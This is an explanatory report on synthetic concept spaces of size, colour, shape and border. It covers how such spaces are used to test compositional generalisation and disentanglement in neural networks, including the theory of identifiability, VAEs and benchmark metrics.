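# Synthetic concept spaces of size, colour, shape and border as tests of what neural networks learn

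## What a compositional concept space is

A compositional concept space is the set of all objects that can be made by choosing one value for each of a few attributes, such as size, colour and shape. Psychologists printed such sets on cards in the 1950s to study how people form categories. Machine-learning researchers now draw them by computer, usually as small images of a single shape on a plain background, and use them to study neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies what the intermediate layers should compute, so it can be unclear what a network has learned even when its answers are right. Drawn shapes are better than photographs for finding out, because nobody has a complete list of what varies in photographs.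 The person who writes the drawing program knows every attribute of every image and decides which combinations go into training.

### Sixteen combinations

An attribute is a property that varies across the images, and a value is one setting of it. For example, images might vary in four attributes with two values each: size (small or large), colour (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and border (none, or a black line around the edge). A combination is one choice of value for every attribute, such as small, red, circle, no border, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. If 0 stands for small, red, circle and no border, and 1 for the alternatives, each combination has a four-digit code from 0000 to 1111.

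The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ. A small red circle and a small blue circle, both without a border, are at distance 1. Each combination has four others at distance 1, six at distance 2, four at distance 3 and one at distance 4. The sixteen combinations are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and moving along an edge changes one attribute.

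*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a compositional concept space. A list of numbers z holds one entry for each attribute, and a drawing process G turns z into an image. The concept space is the set of all possible z. The definition assumes that the entries vary independently, so the probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of its entries: P(z) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_d). It also assumes that G is invertible, meaning that no two lists produce the same image, so z can be recovered from the image.

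One combination of concept values can correspond to many images. Park and colleagues made 2,048 images for each combination, with the object in random positions. In Shapes2D, an image set that *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) takes from earlier work by Okawa and colleagues, "large" and "red" each cover a range of sizes or hues. The ranges for different values can be close together. In the training images of *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), for example, one of the red squares is slightly orange, and a medium-sized circle is hardly bigger than a small blue square.

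### Two meanings of "concept"

Papers in this area use "concept" in two ways, which give very different counts. In the first use, a concept is a single value, such as "red". *CtD* (2026), a study of neural networks that develop a shared code for describing images, works with five shapes, six colours, three horizontal positions and three vertical ones. It counts 17 concepts (5 + 6 + 3 + 3), which form 5 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations. The running example has eight concepts under this definition.

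In the second use, a concept is a rule, such as "large and red", that sorts objects into members and non-members. This is the older meaning. *Kandinsky Patterns* (2019) cites the standard machine-learning definition, that concept learning means inferring a yes/no function from examples of its inputs and outputs, and traces it to the psychology of the 1950s. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) still uses "concept" in this sense. It reuses 108 rules from an experiment by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, including one that says an object is "wudsy" if it is blue or a circle. "Rule concept" is the safer name for this kind of category.

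The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made a similar distinction in his theory of conceptual spaces. As *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) summarises it, "red" is a property, a region within the single domain of colour, while "apple" is a full concept that spans several domains. Park and colleagues instead use "concept" for the axis itself, so colour is one concept and size another. Their "concept class" is a set of objects that share certain fixed values, such as "blue circles" or "large blue circles".

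The simplest rule concepts are conjunctions, which join conditions by "and". A conjunction can fix each of the four attributes to either value or leave it free, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possibilities. One leaves every attribute free and so admits every object. Eight fix a single attribute, one for each value. Another 24 fix two attributes, 32 fix three, and 16 fix all four and so pick out one combination each. A category can include or exclude each of the sixteen combinations separately, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 categories, most of which are not conjunctions. For example, "blue or a circle" admits twelve of the sixteen combinations, and no conjunction admits exactly those twelve.

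### What a hold-out test measures

Each layer of a network turns an input image into a list of numbers, called activations, which are the layer's representation of the image. To find out whether a representation contains information about an attribute such as colour, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the activations. A probe can also classify images that a network has generated. Park and colleagues trained one to identify the colour, size and shape of the objects in their generator's images, so that people didn't have to check each image.

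A successful probe does not show that a representation is factorised, with a separate part for each attribute. Suppose one network represents the four attributes with four numbers, one for each, so that changing one number changes the colour and leaves the rest alone. This representation is factorised. Another network uses sixteen numbers, one for each combination of attributes, and switches on only one at a time. This representation is a lookup table. If all sixteen combinations appear in training, the probe's accuracy is the same for both. A probe for blue works perfectly even on the lookup table, because it only has to add up the eight numbers for combinations that include blue.

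A held-out combination never appears in training, although each of its values does. For example, a network could be trained on a base combination, the small red circle without a border (0000), and on the four combinations that differ from it in one attribute: the large red circle, the small blue circle, the small red square and the small red circle with a border. These five include all eight values and leave eleven combinations unseen. Six of the eleven, such as the large blue circle without a border, differ from the base in two attributes and lie at distance 1 from the nearest trained combination. Four differ from the base in three attributes and lie at distance 2. The large blue square with a border differs in all four and lies at distance 3. Correct behaviour on these eleven is called compositional generalisation. The lookup table cannot achieve it, because the numbers for the missing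 combinations were never switched on in training.

The choice of training combinations matters, even when every value is included. Two opposite corners, 0000 and 1111, contain all eight values, but everything blue in them is also large, square and bordered, so no learner could work out which attribute the word "blue" refers to. Adding the four combinations that each change a single attribute removes that particular confusion.

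The five training combinations do not settle which rule defines "blue". They include only one blue object, the small blue circle without a border, so the rules "blue", "small and blue" and "blue circle without a border" all fit. A conjunction that fits must fix colour to blue, but it can leave each of the other three attributes free or fix it to its base value, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conjunctions. If a category can be any set of combinations, the training data settle five memberships and leave eleven open, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 categories fit. These categories differ only on the held-out combinations. A network can therefore fail to label the large blue square as blue without contradicting its training data. The test measures a preference for the rule that uses colour alone, and this preference comes from the network's design and training.

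Published hold-out tests differ a lot in difficulty. In the two-attribute version that Park and colleagues used, training covers large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test is the small blue circle, one step from the nearest trained combination. *Complexity Induction* (2026) crosses three shapes with four colours and holds out two of the twelve combinations, red circle and yellow triangle in one version, green circle and blue triangle in the other. Each of these colours still appears in training on two other shapes, and the held-out combinations are again at distance 1. Shapes2D is sparser. It has 6,000 images, with 1,500 for each training combination, so training covers four of its eight combinations. An accuracy of 90% would mean rather different things in these designs, so the distances are worth checking before comparing scores.

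### Why border is an awkward attribute

All of this concerns labels, which can combine freely even when the images do not show it. *CtD* includes a set of QR codes that encode much the same attribute information as a set of described objects (shape, colour, size, age, material). The combinations are as orderly as before, but no part of a QR code corresponds to "red". The networks in that study had more trouble developing a compositional code from these images.

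Border has a milder form of the same problem. Size, colour and shape are properties of one filled region, whereas a border is a second element drawn on top of it. It follows the outline, so a circle's border is a ring and a square's is a frame, and no single set of pixels represents "border" in both. It also covers part of the fill. If the small square is 10 pixels wide and the large one 20, a one-pixel line just inside the edge covers 36 of the small square's 100 pixels and 76 of the large square's 400. Adding a border therefore hides 36% of the small square's colour but only 19% of the large one's. Drawing the line outside the edge would leave the fill intact, but the squares would grow to 12 and 22 pixels, so changing the border would also change the size. For border, then, the concept signal, which is Park and colleagues' term for how strongly the image changes when one attribute changes,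 depends on the values of the other attributes.

The border's own colour causes a harder problem. If the line is always black, all sixteen combinations are possible and a designer can draw them equally often. If the line may also be white, border colour becomes a fifth attribute, which gives 32 combinations in principle. But a shape without a border has no border colour, so "no border, black" and "no border, white" are the same picture. Only 24 distinct pictures exist, because each of the eight combinations of size, colour and shape can have no line, a black line or a white one. Keeping the duplicates violates one of the two assumptions in the formal definition, that the drawing process is invertible, because two lists of values give one image. Forbidding them violates the other, that the attributes are independent. A simple fix is to treat border as one attribute with three values.

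No choice of images can remove this kind of dependence, because a border that is absent has no colour. A designer can also create a dependence by choosing what to draw, and that kind can be removed. Part of *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (2021), for example, uses training images in which yellow shapes on the left of the canvas are mostly big. Drawing more small yellow shapes on the left would undo that.

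### The psychologists' cards

The psychologists who first used such materials largely avoided the difficulty, because their borders belonged to the card and not to the shape. Some earlier materials had no borders. Epstein (1982), in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*, describes wooden blocks that Lev Vygotsky and his colleagues used, which varied in colour, shape, size and height and had a nonsense syllable on the underside. The deck that became famous has 81 cards and comes from *A Study of Thinking* (1956), by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin. Lyle (1974), who used the deck in a doctoral experiment, describes its four attributes in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*. Each card has one to three figures, all of the same shape (circle, cross or square) and the same colour (green, red or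 black), and one to three borders. The borders are always black, and size is not among the attributes.

The 81 cards are the combinations of four attributes with three values each. They are unrelated to the 81 conjunctions counted above, although both numbers are 3⁴. There are 4⁴ = 256 conjunctions over this deck, since each attribute can take any of three values or stay free. People had to find a hidden rule of this sort by choosing cards, starting from one card that satisfied it. A rule that fits the first card can only keep or drop each of its four values, so excluding the empty rule leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules, the figure Lyle gives.

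Suppes and Rosenthal-Hill (1968), in *Concept Formation by Kindergarten Children in a Card-Sorting Task*, made a smaller deck for children of about six. Four shapes (square, triangle, circle, diamond), four colours and four borders (striped, dotted, plain or solid black) gave 64 cards. Here too the border ran around the edge of the card. The colour filled the background between the border and the shape. The paper calls shape a "dimension" and square an "attribute", the reverse of the usage in this report.

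### Modern image sets

No standard dataset has exactly the four attributes of the running example, but Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) made an image set that does for their paper *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*. They trained one network to choose examples that would teach a concept to another. For part of that work they used images of 25 × 25 pixels in three sizes, three colours and two shapes, with a solid border or none, which makes 36 combinations. Each concept is a rule that fixes one to three of the attributes, and there are 107 such rules. To teach "red", the teaching network picked a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one, which share only their colour.

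Among datasets intended for wider use, ConceptShapes comes close to a compositional concept space. Opsahl and Antun (2024) released it in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* to test networks that predict named attributes on the way to their final answer. It has five two-valued attributes: size, outline thickness, fill colour, outline colour and stripes. An optional extension adds four more for the background. The outline is thin or thick but never absent, so it always has a colour. Each image holds two shapes, and the pair is the class that the network has to name. A setting s controls how closely the other attributes follow the class. At 0.5 they are independent of it, and at 1 the class determines them. Opsahl and Antun ran their main experiments at 0.98, so anyone who wants shape to vary independently of the other attributes has to generate the images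 at 0.5.

Most other sets don't vary the border. The best known, dSprites, doesn't vary colour either. *VQEL* (2025), another study of networks that develop a code, describes it as 737,280 black-and-white images that vary in shape, scale, rotation and position. Researchers also reduce large sets to the attributes they need. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) uses only two attributes from each of its sets but gives them many values, up to 60 kinds of animal on 60 backgrounds.

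| Image set | Attributes (number of values) | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for teaching rule concepts | size (3), colour (3), shape (2), border (2) | 36 combinations | Milli and colleagues |
| ConceptShapes, basic version | size, outline thickness, fill colour, outline colour, stripes (2 each) | 32 combinations for each pair of shapes; 10, 15 or 21 pairs; 1,000 images per pair in the experiments | Opsahl and Antun |
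| Coloured shapes for image generators | colour, size, shape (2 each) | 8 combinations; 2,048 images for each one used | Park and colleagues |
| Shapes2D | shape, colour, size (2 each) | 8 combinations; 6,000 images | *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* |
| Shapes made with Spriteworld | shape, colour, size, vertical position (3 each) | 81 combinations; 3,000 training images | *The Conceptual VAE* |
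| Uniformly coloured shapes | shape, colour, size (3 each) | 27 combinations; 24,300 training images | *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* |
| Noisy coloured shapes | shape (3), colour (4) | 12 combinations | *Complexity Induction* |
| SHAPE | shape (5), colour (6), horizontal position (3), vertical position (3) | 270 combinations | *CtD* |
| dSprites | shape, scale, rotation, horizontal and vertical position | 737,280 images | *VQEL* |
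| FunnySprites | shape (14), colour (14) | 196 combinations | *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* |
| Shapes3D, reduced to two attributes | scale (8), object hue (8) | 64 combinations | *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* |

Apart from ConceptShapes, these sets put one object in each image. When an image contains several objects, a network must also keep track of which values belong to the same object, which is called binding. An image of a red circle and a blue square contains the same four values as one of a blue circle and a red square, so a list of the values present cannot distinguish them. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) uses two multi-object sets to test CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. One combines coloured shapes in each image, using six shapes and seven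 colours. The other, CLEVR-HOPE, shows three-dimensional scenes in which each object has a shape, a colour, a material and a size, with captions that describe, for example, a large red rubber sphere and a small blue metallic cube.

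## What theory says about recovering attributes from images

In hold-out tests, the experimenter has already chosen size, colour, shape and border as the attributes that vary. A network trained only on unlabelled images isn't given these attributes. It can learn latent variables, which are numbers computed from an image that suffice to redraw it, but these variables need not correspond to separate attributes such as size and colour. Identifiability is the problem of whether the images alone determine the attributes. They don't, so most of the theory concerns what else is needed to recover them.

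### The variational autoencoder and the beta-VAE

Most methods for disentanglement without labels start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress and redraw images. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable, which define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution q(z|x) over the codes z that could have produced the image. The decoder turns a code into an image, and p(x|z) is the probability of the image x given the code z. The prior p(z) is the distribution of codes before the VAE receives any image, and it usually makes every latent variable an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

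Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the training images. That would mean adding up over all possible codes, so a VAE maximises a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. To estimate it, the training program picks a random code from the encoder's Gaussian, runs the decoder on it and compares the result with the original image. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it pulls the encoder's output towards the prior. The two sides of the inequality differ by KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), the encoder's error about which codes could have produced the image, so a perfect encoder would make them equal.

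For Gaussians, the second term is a sum over the latent variables, where a variable with mean μ and variance σ² adds ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). A variable that ignores the image has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds nothing. One with mean 2 and variance 0.01 adds about 3.8. Encoding information about the image therefore increases this term, and the bound improves only if the redrawing gets better by more than that increase.

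Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE in 2017. It multiplies the second term by a number β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

When β is 1, the model is an ordinary VAE. When β is 4, the variable that had a penalty of 3.8 has a penalty of about 15.2. The larger penalty is meant to make the network use each latent variable for one attribute. According to *The Conceptual VAE*, values of β above 1 can produce latent variables for the lighting of a face or the width of a chair, whereas nothing in the ordinary VAE pushes it towards such a code. The prior doesn't, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction.

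### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that two latent variables control a drawing, z₁ for size and z₂ for hue, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. A second decoder could take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and then draw as the first decoder does, producing the same images with the same frequencies. Changing u₁ alone changes both size and hue, but the images provide no evidence for the first description over the second.

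The general result comes from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). If two or more latent variables have a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d), then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z almost everywhere. One can construct such a function by stretching each variable into a Gaussian, rotating, and stretching back, so the result also covers non-Gaussian variables, such as uniform ones. A code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and the method that found it cannot determine which of the two generated its data.

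*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely many images, so more data would not help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that independent sources are unidentifiable after an arbitrary nonlinear mixing. Locatello and colleagues mainly added an explicit construction of the fully entangled alternative.

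The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating images, but real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. A VAE's design favours some directions over others, which is an example of an inductive bias. Its encoder treats the latent variables as uncorrelated and gives each its own variance, so a rotated code may fit less well than the original. Locatello and colleagues argue that success requires a model whose inductive bias singles out some solutions and matches the data, so that those solutions are the right ones. They published the theorem with a large experiment testing whether existing methods achieve this in practice.

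The theorem concerns continuous variables, so the sixteen combinations can only illustrate it. Suppose that all sixteen images are equally frequent and that a model describes each with four independent bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Every four-bit code then has probability 1/16, so any one-to-one assignment of images to codes fits the frequencies perfectly. There are 16! such assignments, about 21 trillion. Reordering the four bits (4! = 24 ways) or swapping 0 and 1 within any of them (2⁴ = 16 ways) keeps the intended attributes, so 24 × 16 = 384 assignments encode size, colour, shape and border. Dividing 16! by 384 gives 54,486,432,000 distinct factorisations, only one of which is the intended one.

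Another way to describe the objects keeps size, shape and border but replaces colour with a bit that is 0 for small red and large blue objects and 1 for small blue and large red ones. The new bit is independent of size, and together they determine colour. Under this description, changing only the size bit turns a small red circle into a large blue one.

Equal frequencies are the worst case for recovering the attributes, yet designers of concept spaces usually draw every combination equally often. Suppose instead that 60% of the objects are blue, 70% large, 80% square and 90% bordered, all independently. The sixteen images then have sixteen different frequencies, and the intended attributes are the only four independent bits that produce them. Changing the distribution doesn't help in this way with the theorem's continuous variables, because a model can transform any of them into a Gaussian.

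### What restores identifiability

Labels help rule out alternative factorisations, but labelling only some of the attributes helps less than one might expect. For the earlier example of sixteen equally frequent images, the table shows how many factorisations still fit when every image has labels for some of the attributes.

| Attributes labelled | Factorisations that still fit |
|---|---|
| none | 54,486,432,000 |
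| one | 33,868,800 |
| two | 41,472 |
| three | 128 |
| four | 1 |

Even when size, colour and shape are labelled, the remaining bit only has to distinguish the bordered version of each of the eight objects from the borderless one. A value of 1 could therefore mean "bordered" for circles and "not bordered" for squares.

Pairs of images can identify the attributes without naming them. Suppose someone supplies pairs and guarantees that the two images in each differ in exactly one attribute, without saying which. The sixteen combinations of attributes form 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 such pairs, which are the edges of a four-dimensional cube. Any assignment of codes that keeps every pair one bit apart must be one of the cube's 384 symmetries, which only reorder the bits or flip their values. All 32 pairs together therefore leave only the intended factorisation. However, whoever chooses the pairs must already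 know what counts as a single change.

Another remedy is an auxiliary variable, which is observed alongside the image and changes how the latent variables are distributed. In the rotation example, suppose z₁ has variance 4 under some condition while z₂ keeps variance 1. The rotated variables then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent, and a model that requires independence within each condition can rule them out. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) restates the exact requirement from earlier work by Hyvärinen and colleagues. For d latent variables, there must be 2d + 1 values of the auxiliary variable across which the slopes and curvatures of the log-densities change in 2d linearly independent ways. Four latent variables therefore require nine values. The curvature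 of a Gaussian's log-density depends only on its variance, so shifting only the means is not enough.

Captions can play a similar role. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) assumes that concepts form a hierarchy with sparse connections, and gives conditions under which pairs of texts and images determine each concept separately. Earlier work under related assumptions could guarantee only that groups of concepts were identifiable, so concepts within a group might still be entangled. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which is about reasoning in language models, proves that discrete latent variables are identifiable if, among other conditions, each has its own observable cue.

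These remedies all add information about the latent variables. The alternative is to restrict the decoder so that it cannot generate the images from a scrambled code.

### The Conceptual VAE

The Conceptual VAE shows what full labelling achieves. It builds on Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, in which every concept is a convex region in a product of domains, meaning that anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance. Gärdenfors supports this with evidence about how people divide up colours and with the relative ease of learning convex regions. "Large and red" fits the theory because it covers one range of sizes and one range of hues. "Blue or a circle" doesn't fit, because a reddish circle and a bluish square both qualify, but a point between them can be a red square, which doesn't.

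Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, replace the sharp edges of these regions with a degree of membership C(z) between 0 and 1. For two points z and z′ and any weight p between 0 and 1, the degree has to satisfy

C(pz + (1 − p)z′) ≥ C(z)^p × C(z′)^(1−p)

A point between two others therefore has a degree of membership in the concept at least as high as a weighted geometric mean of their degrees. Gaussian curves satisfy this condition. The degree for a combination is the product of one curve per domain. For "large red circle", these are the curves for "large", "red" and "circle".

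In the Conceptual VAE, each domain gets one latent variable, and each value gets its own Gaussian on that variable, with a learned mean and variance. In one trained model, the means for blue, green and red were −0.77, −0.08 and 0.83. The objective is the same as the ordinary VAE's, except that the second term becomes KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c)), where c is the image's label. For a medium green triangle at the bottom, training pulls the colour variable towards the Gaussian for "green", the size variable towards the one for "medium", and so on. A rotated code would do badly, because a variable that mixed colour and size would give small green and large green objects different positions, and one narrow Gaussian could not fit both.

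The images were the Spriteworld shapes, which vary in position instead of border. To classify an image, the program chooses the Gaussian in each domain that is nearest to the encoder's output, measured by the same divergence. Accuracy on 300 test images was 1.00 for colour and shape, 0.99 for size and 0.97 for position. Some errors were expected because neighbouring ranges of size and of position touch. The separation wasn't perfect either, because one of the two spare latent variables, which were there to take up leftover variation, carried some information about size.

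Although the labels carry no order and the starting means were random, "medium" ended up between "small" and "large". With seven colours, the order along the colour variable was blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green, which is the colour circle cut at one point. Other runs seemed to cut it elsewhere. This structure came from the images and the network's biases, so even a model trained with labels learns some things without supervision.

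The method still works well when some labels are missing. With two of the four labels on each image, and 6,000 training images instead of 3,000, accuracy stayed at 0.98 or above. With one label per image and 12,000 images, accuracy was still 1.00 for colour and shape but fell to 0.95 for size and 0.92 for position. The one-label version was harder to train, and the reported model needed extra weight on the one label present.

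The label could also serve as the auxiliary variable in Hyvärinen and colleagues' condition. With three values per attribute, each latent variable's Gaussian can change in two independent ways, so four attributes give the eight changes the condition requires. With two values, as in the sixteen-combination space, each Gaussian can change in only one way, which gives only four. The attributes might still be recoverable in this smaller space, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The Conceptual VAE avoids the need for the condition by tying each label to a latent variable in advance, so its success is not evidence that a network would find the attributes unaided.

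*The Conceptual VAE* leaves open whether its model can generalise compositionally, for example by recognising a red circle after seeing only red squares and blue circles, though it suggests that the model's structure should help.

### When a decoder can draw held-out combinations

A disentangled code doesn't determine what image a decoder will produce for a new combination of attributes. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that two decoders can use the same disentangled latent variables and agree on all the training images, yet differ on every other combination. Guaranteeing the correct image for a new combination requires some restriction that relates it to the combinations seen in training.

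The simplest restriction is that the image is a sum of parts that each depend on one attribute, but real drawings don't satisfy it. If they did, the base image and the four images that each change one attribute would determine the other eleven. For example, the large blue circle would equal, pixel by pixel, the large red circle plus the small blue circle minus the small red circle. In the middle of the picture, this sum correctly gives red + blue − red = blue. But the outer part of the large circle lies outside both small ones, where the two backgrounds cancel and red remains, so the result is a small blue disc inside a red ring.

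The same arithmetic tests any two attributes. Draw the four images that cross them, and check whether the two pairs of opposite corners have the same sum at every pixel. Border and colour fail if the line lies inside the edge, because red and blue pixels both turn black there. A line outside the edge passes with colour but fails with size, since the line moves when the object grows. Size and shape fail as well, at the corners of the large square. (The sum may hold for a network's internal codes where it fails for pixels, which is what research on linearly factored embeddings examines.)

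Additivity suits scenes of several separate objects much better, and Lachapelle and colleagues' theorems address such scenes. They divide the latent variables into blocks, one for each object, and write the image as f(z) = Σ f_B(z_B), where z_B holds the variables in block B. An encoder and an additive decoder learn to reconstruct the training images without labels. If the reconstruction is exact and some technical conditions hold, each learned block corresponds to one true block, although the variables inside a block may stay entangled. One condition is that the true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear, because a linear one would again allow the rotation. Another is that the training codes form a single connected region. The latent variables do not have to be independent.

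The learned decoder then also draws new combinations of the blocks correctly. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls that moved up and down, leaving out of training every image with both balls in the upper half. On the omitted images, the match between learned and true latent variables averaged 89.5 out of 100 for the additive decoder and 73.7 for an unrestricted one. They also warn that some new combinations may make no sense, such as two balls in the same place. The combination "no border, white" would be a similar case.

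Additive decoders cannot model occlusion. When one ball moves in front of another, pixels of the rear ball disappear even though its own latent variables haven't changed, and no sum of separate parts can produce that change. For their experiments with balls that moved in two dimensions, Lachapelle and colleagues discarded every image in which one ball hid the other.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for occlusion. They describe an image as f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)). Each component function φ_k draws one object, called a sprite, on its own canvas, and the composition function C lays the canvases over each other. Their theorem guarantees that a model that fits the training images exactly will also be right on new combinations if four main conditions hold:

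- The model uses the true composition function, so C must be known.
- Every setting of every sprite occurs somewhere in training.
- For every setting of a sprite, the training images together reveal all of its pixels.
- The functions are smooth enough, and the model's components agree with the true ones at one starting point.

The proof reconstructs each component function from its rates of change. If C adds the canvases, moving one sprite changes the image by exactly the change in that sprite's canvas. If one sprite can hide another, a single image may not show all of this change, which is why the condition about revealed pixels is needed. Unlike Lachapelle and colleagues, Wiedemer and colleagues give the model the true latent values during training.

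Their experiment used two sprites. In the training set, one sprite stayed at a base setting while the other varied, much like the base-plus-single-changes design. The front sprite had two base settings so that it didn't always hide the same part of the rear one. The table gives R² scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always producing the average image. The last three rows are for models with separate components.

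| Model and training set | R² on the kind of images in training | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, one sprite held at base | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Separate components, one sprite held at base | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same, with a range of positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Same, with sprites always close together | not available | 0.589 |

When a range of positions was missing, the errors were concentrated in that range. When the sprites were kept close together, the front one always hid parts of the rear one. Results on this training set varied a lot between runs.

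Occlusion alone therefore doesn't break this theorem, so long as the training images show every hidden part at some point. A border is harder to cover because the line must follow the shape's outline. If the filled shape is one component and the line another, borderless images of each filled shape would reveal the pixels that the line hides. But the line's canvas would depend on size and shape, while the theorem lets each canvas depend only on its own latent variables. The composition function C would have to trace the outline itself. Separating size from shape raises the same difficulty. One component could supply a template and another a scale, but C would then have to do the resizing. Moving more of the drawing program into C leaves less for the network to learn, and the theorem then assumes most of what a hold-out test is meant to find out. In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment, size,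 colour and shape all sit inside a single component, so the result concerns new pairings of sprites, not new combinations of attributes within one object.

Both theorems also rely on continuous latent variables, because their proofs use rates of change, which an attribute with two fixed values doesn't have. Image sets in which "large" or "red" covers a range of values come closer to meeting this requirement, but a border is still either present or absent.

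### From exact fits to real training

The guarantees for decoders assume a perfect fit to the training distribution. Real training stops at a small error, and Wiedemer and colleagues leave open how large the error on new combinations could then be. Results can also depend on the random starting point. Lachapelle and colleagues trained each model from ten such points. With the additive decoder, most runs recovered the latent variables almost perfectly, but a few did badly on the same data.

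The theorem on additive decoders also assumes that there are as many learned latent variables as true ones. A network may have to represent more attributes than its activations have dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with three attributes represented in two dimensions, with at most two attributes active at once. Different sets of attributes can then produce the same activations, so a linear probe that works on the training combinations may fail on held-out ones. Sparse coding, which looks for the fewest active attributes that explain the activations, recovered the attributes in this example.

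A network can succeed even when a condition does not hold. Wiedemer and colleagues also trained a model whose components had transparent pixels, for which no training set could satisfy the condition about revealed pixels. The model reached 0.979 on all combinations, the best score in the study.

The single network's failure is harder to explain. It scored 0.931 when its training images covered all combinations, so it could draw them. When trained on the restricted set, it fitted those images almost as well as the model with separate components but did badly on the other combinations. Different functions can fit such a set, and these theorems don't predict which one an unrestricted network will learn.

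## Benchmark comparisons of disentanglement methods

Despite the impossibility theorem, a method can succeed on particular image sets if its built-in biases happen to suit them. Researchers have tested this by training thousands of models on image sets with known attributes and scoring how closely each latent variable corresponds to a single attribute.

### dSprites and 3D Shapes

Most of these comparisons include dSprites, a set of images that each show a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. *IB-GAN* (2025) lists 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The set contains every combination once, for a total of 737,280 images, each 64 × 64 pixels. A variant called Color-dSprites adds colour.

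Each image in 3D Shapes, also called Shapes3D, shows a single object in a simple room. The floor, wall and object each come in ten hues, and there are four shapes, eight sizes and fifteen viewing angles, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 4 × 8 × 15 = 480,000 images. The set varies size, colour and shape, but not border.

Because every combination occurs exactly once, the attributes are independent, as the standard methods assume. Orientation in dSprites causes a small problem, however, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. The image therefore doesn't always determine the orientation, and a model can lose points for failing to recover it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* uses only the hearts for this reason.

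### Two scores for a code

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures whether one latent variable tells much more about an attribute than any other does. Let v₁, …, v_K be the attributes, H(vₖ) the entropy of attribute k (how uncertain its value is, in bits) and I(z; vₖ) the number of bits that latent variable z provides about it. If z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the most and second most informative latent variables for that attribute, then

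MIG = (1/K) × Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

The DCI disentanglement score, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), starts from the latent variables instead. One trains a predictor for each attribute and records how important each latent variable is to it. Let Rⱼₖ be the importance of latent variable j for attribute k. The score is then

Pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σₖ Rⱼₖ

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ

D = Σⱼ wⱼ Dⱼ

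where wⱼ is latent variable j's share of all the importance. Dⱼ is 1 if the variable matters for only one attribute and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.

A representation can get a perfect mutual information gap (MIG) of 1 even when one latent variable mixes two attributes. If the sixteen combinations of size, colour, shape and border are equally frequent, each attribute has an entropy of 1 bit. One latent variable could have four values, one for each pairing of size with colour, while two others hold shape and border. The mixed variable then provides the full bit about size, and no other variable provides any, so the gap for size is 1. The same is true of colour. Shape and border each have their own variable, so their gaps are also 1, and the MIG is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.

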